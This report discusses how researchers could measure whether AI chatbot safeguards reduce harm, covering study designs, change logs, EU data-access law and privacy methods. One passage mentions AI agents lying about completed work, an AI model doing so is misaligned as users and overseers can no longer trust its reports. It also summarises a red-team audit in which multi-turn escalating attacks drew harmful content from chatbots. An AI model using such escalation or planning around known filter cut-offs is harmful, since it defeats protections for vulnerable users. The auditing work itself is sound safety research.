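Counting misuse by account makes any ban look perfect, because a closed account can't be used. The company can recognise some returning users by their phone numbers, payment cards or devices, but the most careful criminals change all three. Victims' reports to the police or banks would help if investigators can trace the reports to a person.

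People who return can also end up in the wrong group. A banned scammer's new account may later score 0.89 and look like an account that narrowly avoided a ban. Researchers should therefore keep each person in the group set by their first borderline score.

A clear fall in fraud per person would support the bans. If the fraud rates were equal on both sides of the cut-off, a ban there would do little more than briefly inconvenience people, and the company might do better to make new accounts harder to open. It could test this by introducing identity checks for new accounts in some countries before others. If banned people return less often where the checks apply, the bans should reduce fraud more there.

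## The data that researchers inside and outside companies need

To study account bans, researchers need each account's first score near the cut-off and a way to recognise people who return under a new name. Outsiders have neither. The company may have both, but it may not have kept the scores of accounts that narrowly escaped a ban.

### The minimum for each design

| Design | Records about the safeguard | Records about people or cases | Easily lost |
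|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Its start date and the dates of all other changes | Weekly harm counts from long before the start | The old classifier, without which the counts aren't comparable |
| Difference-in-differences | Start date in each country, app or age group | Outcomes in every group, before and after | Users who later left |
| Synthetic control | Start date, and a list of places that never got it | The same outcome in many places over many months | Data from places without the safeguard |
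| Regression discontinuity | The cut-off on each date, and any rule that overrides it | Each case's first score, what the company did, and what happened later | Scores below the cut-off |
| Comparison of reviewers | How the queue assigned cases | Reviewer, decision and later outcome for each case | Cases that ended without action |
| Outage | When it began and ended | Traffic and harm, counted by a system that kept working | Whatever the broken part should have recorded |
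| Randomised holdout | The odds of the lottery and the group each user drew | Outcomes for everyone in both groups | Users who later left |

Researchers need a company to record the messages it lets through as well as those it blocks, because the allowed messages are the comparison group. The company has few other reasons to record them. To save space, it could keep every score within 0.05 of the blocking cut-off and a random 1% of the rest. If it deletes conversations after a month, it can first run a fixed classifier over them and keep the scores, along with a small sample of text for people to label later.

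Injuries and thefts happen outside the chatbot, so researchers also have to link the company's records to those of hospitals, police forces or banks. A trusted intermediary, such as a national statistics office, can do this without showing either side the other's files. The company and the hospitals use the same secret formula to replace names with codes. The intermediary then matches the codes and gives researchers the combined records.

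Imperfect matching has little effect on the estimated percentage reduction if the intermediary finds the same share of patients in both groups. Suppose 100 users without a safeguard and 80 users with it go to hospital. If the intermediary finds 60% of the patients in each group, the counts are 60 and 48, which is still a 20% reduction. But if the safeguard leads some users to give false names, the intermediary might find only 50% of the patients in that group. The counts would then be 60 and 40, and the apparent reduction would be a third.

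### Why the change log comes first

A change log is a dated list of every change a company makes to its product. Without one, researchers can measure a difference accurately and still not know what caused it.

In Canada in 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman tested four chatbots with 420 simulated attacks for *Online Harms AI Audit*. An AI model opened each conversation with a harmless topic and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns, and another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The researchers attacked ChatGPT both on its public website and through the API, which lets developers build the model into their own apps and usually has fewer filters.

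The attacks succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% of the time on the website. It would be natural to credit the website's filters with the difference of 24 percentage points. But the API gave the researchers a model called GPT-5.3-chat, while the website mostly gave their free account the smaller GPT-5.3-mini (93%) and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5 (7%). The difference therefore has at least two parts:

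−24 points = (effect of the website's filters) + (effect of using other models)

Attacks on the website's models succeeded 38% of the time. Steel and colleagues say they can't tell whether the filters had no effect or lowered the success rate from a higher level, such as 70%. A record of which filters acted on which replies would have helped them tell.

Google released a new version of Gemini partway through the audit, which the researchers noticed because the website displayed the new name. When they repeated their API tests, the overall success rate of attacks had barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts to get self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful attempts to get bullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. With so few attempts, luck may account for part of either change. Still, if Google had introduced a self-harm filter that week, anyone who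 didn't know about the new model could have credited the filter with a 60% reduction in successful attacks.

A useful log can be short. The entries below are invented.

| Time | What changed | Who got the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:00 | Filter blocks messages from a score of 0.80 instead of 0.85 | Everyone in Canada | Planned test |
| 10 March, 09:00 | New model replaces the old one | A random 20% of users in every country | Lower running costs |
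| 12 March, 18:30–22:30 | Filter stops working | Everyone | Faulty update |

Researchers can compare Canada with other countries from 3 to 10 March, and they know the stricter filter newly blocks only messages that score between 0.80 and 0.85. From 10 March, a lottery determines who gets the new model, so users of the old one are a fair comparison group. The last entry gives the exact limits of an outage. The listed reasons show whether a change followed a run of bad incidents.

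The company also needs to record which version produced each reply. A daily record for each user isn't enough, because ChatGPT's website sometimes switched models mid-conversation. When a companion app runs on another company's model, both companies need a log. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how information about deployed AI is spread among the companies that host models, those that build apps on them, and the people who use them.

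Outside researchers rarely get any of this data. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six AI developers and found that most did not make clear which model version or filters researchers were testing. Two years later, Steel and colleagues audited four companies and found that only Anthropic had disclosed which filters protect its own chatbot.

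Researchers can partly make up for a missing log by sending the same questions to a chatbot every week and saving the answers. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that this monitoring must be continuous, because nobody can find out later how last year's chatbot would have answered a question it was never asked. In September 2025, their system, AI Watchman, recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. A Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news at the time, but Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know the cause.

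Such monitoring is cheap. The Canadian audit spent about $42 on API access, although it also used a university's computers. Random variation is a harder problem. When Steel and colleagues repeated the same attack, it worked on some attempts and failed on others in 27% of cases, so a single failed test is poor evidence that a company changed anything. Weekly tests can also show only when a change happened, and only for accounts like the test accounts, while the company knows who else got the change and why.

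### How researchers lost access to social media data

Researchers could do much of the work on platform moderation because Twitter and Reddit once let them download posts freely. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on its platforms, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. She also describes a natural experiment that outsiders may be unable to study as a result. Meta has agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar protections for British users. If British teenagers get them later, they could serve as a comparison group, but only for researchers with data from both countries.

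Data that a company volunteers can be wrong. In 2018 academics founded Social Science One, a partnership through which Facebook gave researchers a huge dataset about the links people saw and shared. Researchers had been using the dataset before an Italian researcher noticed in 2021 that its figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect.

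An omission like this can badly distort an average. Suppose untrustworthy links made up 4% of what politically engaged users saw and 1% of what the others saw, and the groups were equally large. The true average would be 2.5%, but the dataset would show 4%. A study of changes over time might still be valid, since the same people were missing before and after, but its result would apply only to the politically engaged half. The Italian researcher could find the error only because there was a second source. A company that shares data should therefore also publish simple totals, such as monthly users by country, so that researchers can check the dataset against them.

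The experiments around the 2020 US election were a much more careful collaboration, but Meta's staff still handled the raw data. Meta also changed its feed during one of the experiments, and the public learned of the change only when other researchers pointed it out.

### What European law offers researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers collect publicly accessible data from these services. It also lets them request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to mental health, or to assess a company's measures against those risks.

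Researchers who want a company's internal data apply to a national regulator, which checks their qualifications and sends the company a request on their behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles many of the requests because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. On its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page, it tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

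The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw, the results of A/B tests (experiments that show different users different versions of a product) and changelogs of moderation systems. These are close to the records that natural experiments need. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on a request, and the company can then object and ask for mediation. One valid objection is that the data don't exist, so the right of access does little to help researchers who need scores that a company has already deleted.

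The first applicants found the procedure difficult. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on monetised political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its application portal, and were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing on five of seven points. Although they worked full-time at universities, they couldn't prove they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

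By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At least one has led to access, which the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. The Commission has also enforced the rules on public data, fining X. In July it accepted X's plan for giving researchers access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

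#### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. If researchers apply for data in early January, the regulator should decide by about the end of April.

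How much data researchers can request under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but most people use the chatbot without searching the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission takes a narrower view, a study of how ChatGPT cites news sites would qualify for data access, but a study of its self-harm filter might not.

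The right to public data is also less useful for studying chatbots than social networks, because conversations with ChatGPT are private, unlike posts on X. The DSA covers risks in the EU, so researchers who want American users as a comparison group would have to argue that they can't measure a European risk without them.

OpenAI will also have to assess its risks and commission an independent audit. Other large services already publish risk assessments and audit reports every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and have built a tool for searching them. The reports may help researchers find out which safeguards exist and what data to request, but they can't replace that data.

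### What AI laws give to regulators

The newer laws on AI developers mostly send information to governments.

| Law | What regulators can get | What researchers can get |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Internal data, for supervision | Public data, and internal data if a regulator approves the request |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, and access to models for testing | Documents that companies publish |
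| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Published safety frameworks, and an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Published safety frameworks |

The American laws mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a company generally won't have to report that a teenager injured himself after talking to its chatbot. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, but only the auditors will get access, and other researchers will see at most a report.

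The AI Act's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They note that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would improve these tests, but tests before release can't supply data on what later happens to users.

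Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes a proposed EU KIDS Act with age restrictions and safety requirements that would cover AI chatbots. The act could create a useful natural experiment if it passes and companies start recording outcomes well before it takes effect.

### Data that outsiders can collect themselves

#### Public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their chats without their names. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two OpenAI researchers tested whether these chats can stand in for the private ones that OpenAI uses in its deployment simulations. They had five newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of the conversations, measured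 how often each of 19 kinds of bad reply occurred, and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

For the three most recent models, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but much too rough to measure the effect of a safeguard that makes a failure 20% less common. Comparing two models on the same prompts should remove part of the error, because both estimates rely on the same outdated conversations. But when Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of failure, the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of only 0.57 with the real ones.

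The errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large for failures connected with AI agents, such as lying about completed work, as for other kinds of failure. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before people used agents much, and it has no data on what users did after their chats.

#### Aggregated usage reports

Anthropic publishes reports on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Its software uses a model to summarise conversations and group them by topic, and leaves out groups that come from too few accounts. Nobody outside the company can use these data to follow one person over time or see who was harmed. But Anthropic also publishes Claude use per person by country and by American state, which researchers need to compare places where many people use a chatbot with places where few do. These figures are of little use for studying teenagers, because Claude is for adults. Similar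 figures from OpenAI would cover far more people.

#### Data donation

Users can also download their chat histories and give them to researchers. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of their data, and several chatbots have an export button. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that companies make it easier to collect data this way.

Donated chat histories can show what one person did across several chatbots, which no single company's data can. For example, researchers can see whether someone whom ChatGPT refused went to a competitor an hour later. Donors can also agree to share their medical records. However, people may delete embarrassing chats before donating, and an exported file is unlikely to contain filter scores. People who had a bad experience may also be more likely to donate. To keep that from biasing a study, researchers should recruit donors before a safeguard launches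 and follow the same people afterwards.

#### Protection for people who test chatbots

Outside researchers who use test accounts risk losing them, because AI companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot, even for research. A proposal on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asks companies to offer a legal safe harbour, meaning that they won't sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and a technical safe harbour, meaning that they won't close those researchers' accounts. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal.

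Account bans can spoil a natural experiment. If a company closes the accounts that send the most dangerous test messages, the remaining accounts will get safer answers on average, and the chatbot will seem to improve. Researchers could count closed accounts separately, but they would still lose part of the data series. A safe harbour protecting researchers from bans would solve this problem, but it wouldn't give anyone access to data on real users.

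### Protecting privacy and what it costs a study

Companies can let researchers analyze data on real users without giving them a copy. The main methods are secure data rooms, aggregate queries and differential privacy, and each makes some study designs harder to carry out.

In a secure data room, researchers analyse individual records on a computer system that they can't copy data out of. The DSA's rules allow regulators to require such a room. Its operator must then give each researcher a personal login, keep a log of what they do, and provide enough computing power. Researchers can follow individuals over time, use exact scores near a cut-off and run as many placebo tests as they like. The drawbacks are mostly delay and weaker checking by others. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that outsiders won't be able to reproduce results if only one team may see the data. Giving a second team access to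 the same room would largely solve this problem, at extra expense.

Aggregate queries give researchers totals, such as the number of flagged users per town, without showing them data on individuals. These systems usually hide small numbers, which can cause bias. Suppose three towns each have 60 flagged users before a filter launches, and 40, 55 and 58 afterwards. The average fall is 9. If the company hides every number below 50, the first town, where the filter worked best, disappears from the later data, and the average fall in the other two is 3.5. Using larger regions or longer periods would avoid this, but would leave fewer places and dates to compare.

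Differential privacy adds random noise to each published number, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most

e^ε

With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so any result is at most 10.5% more likely with that person's data than without it. If a count includes each person at most once, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 people here.

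Whether that matters depends on how common the harm is. The table shows a safeguard that prevents 20% of injuries, in two studies of different sizes.

| | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Injured users without the safeguard | 400 | 4,000 |
| Injured users with it | 320 | 3,200 |
| Difference | 80 | 800 |
| Standard error without added noise | 27 | 85 |
| Standard error with added noise | 33 | 87 |

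The noise barely affects the larger study, but it cuts the smaller study's statistical power from about 85% to 67%. It doesn't bias the estimate, and researchers who know its size can widen their margins of error to account for it.

Publishing repeated counts is a bigger problem, because privacy losses add up whenever the same person could appear in several of them. Suppose a company wants to publish 100 weekly counts of harm among the same users, with a total ε of 1. If it divides this equally, each count gets ε = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of about 141. For a harm that affects 200 users a week, a sudden fall of 20% would be very hard to see. Researchers can reuse published counts without further loss of privacy, so they should agree on the most important ones, including those for placebo tests, before the company adds the noise.

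Noise does the most damage to a regression discontinuity if the company adds it to the scores. A message with a true score of 0.79 could then appear as 0.81, and researchers would put it on the wrong side of a cut-off at 0.80. Facebook also added noise to the Social Science One dataset, though this was unrelated to the missing users.

A data room seems the best choice for most studies of AI safeguards, because the other methods work poorly for rare harms and exact scores. Aggregate totals are often good enough for comparing whole countries.

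### Companies' objections and the replies

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and Stein and Dunlop warn that governments' scanning of chats would limit political freedom. One reply is that most study designs don't need chat text, only times, versions, scores and outcomes. Stein and Dunlop also point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies and publishes figures based on it.

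That reply is only partly convincing, because a birth date and the day of a hospital visit can identify someone even without a name, and somebody has to read a sample of conversations to check a classifier. Companies' own staff and contractors already read some conversations, so a small sample in a data room would add less risk than it first appears, though it would still add some. Asking users for permission would make the sample less typical.

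Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside evaluators with deep access to a model can work out details of its design, but a study of a safeguard's effects doesn't need that kind of access. Under the DSA, commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing access to data, though they can justify tighter conditions, such as a data room.

The data could also help attackers. Someone who knows a filter's exact cut-off, or the hours when it tends to fail, can plan around it. But a regression discontinuity needs only each message's distance from the cut-off, so the company can subtract the cut-off from every score before sharing the scores. It can also wait to publish the log until it has replaced the filter. Charnock and colleagues think the risk would probably be manageable with further protections that other industries use, including temporary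 accounts, records of every file opened, and supervised reading rooms. That seems right for a self-harm filter, since few of its users are trying to defeat it. But a single leak about a biological weapons filter could do more damage than the study is worth, so a government laboratory may be a better place for that work than a university.

Outside access takes up staff time. A company needs people to explain the data and check what leaves the data room, and its safety staff may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single contact person. A change log also saves staff time, because researchers don't have to ask engineers to remember what they changed two years ago.

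### Records that disappear

A company can also go out of business. In early December 2026, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at a bankruptcy auction, subject to court approval. Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

Children's private chats are the best evidence of what happened when Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors. There are good reasons not to sell these records, but they could be lost if nobody keeps them. The 17-year-olds in the study proposed earlier have all turned 18 since the ban, so their records may survive if the company goes by users' current age. Younger teenagers' records probably won't move to the buyer, and the ban may have affected those teenagers quite differently.

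Researchers could study how the ban on open-ended chat changed users' time on the app without seeing their chats. The company could give a court or regulator a file with a code for each account, the user's month of birth, the daily minutes of use, and the date open-ended chat ended. If an intermediary could use the codes to find the same people in hospital records, researchers could also look for changes in self-harm.
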